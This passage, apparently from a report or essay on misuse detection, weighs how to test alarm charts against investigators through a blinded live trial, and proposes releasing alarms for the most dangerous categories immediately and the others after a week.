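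If the replay went well, the provider could run the charts live for six months, hide the alarms from its investigators, and then compare the alarm dates with the dates when the investigators found the misuse. A live trial would include whatever misuse is current, and nobody could tune the thresholds to it. But the company would be withholding warnings of real harm. Releasing alarms for the most dangerous categories immediately, and all others after a week, would limit the damage and still show in most cases whether the charts or the investigators detected the misuse first.
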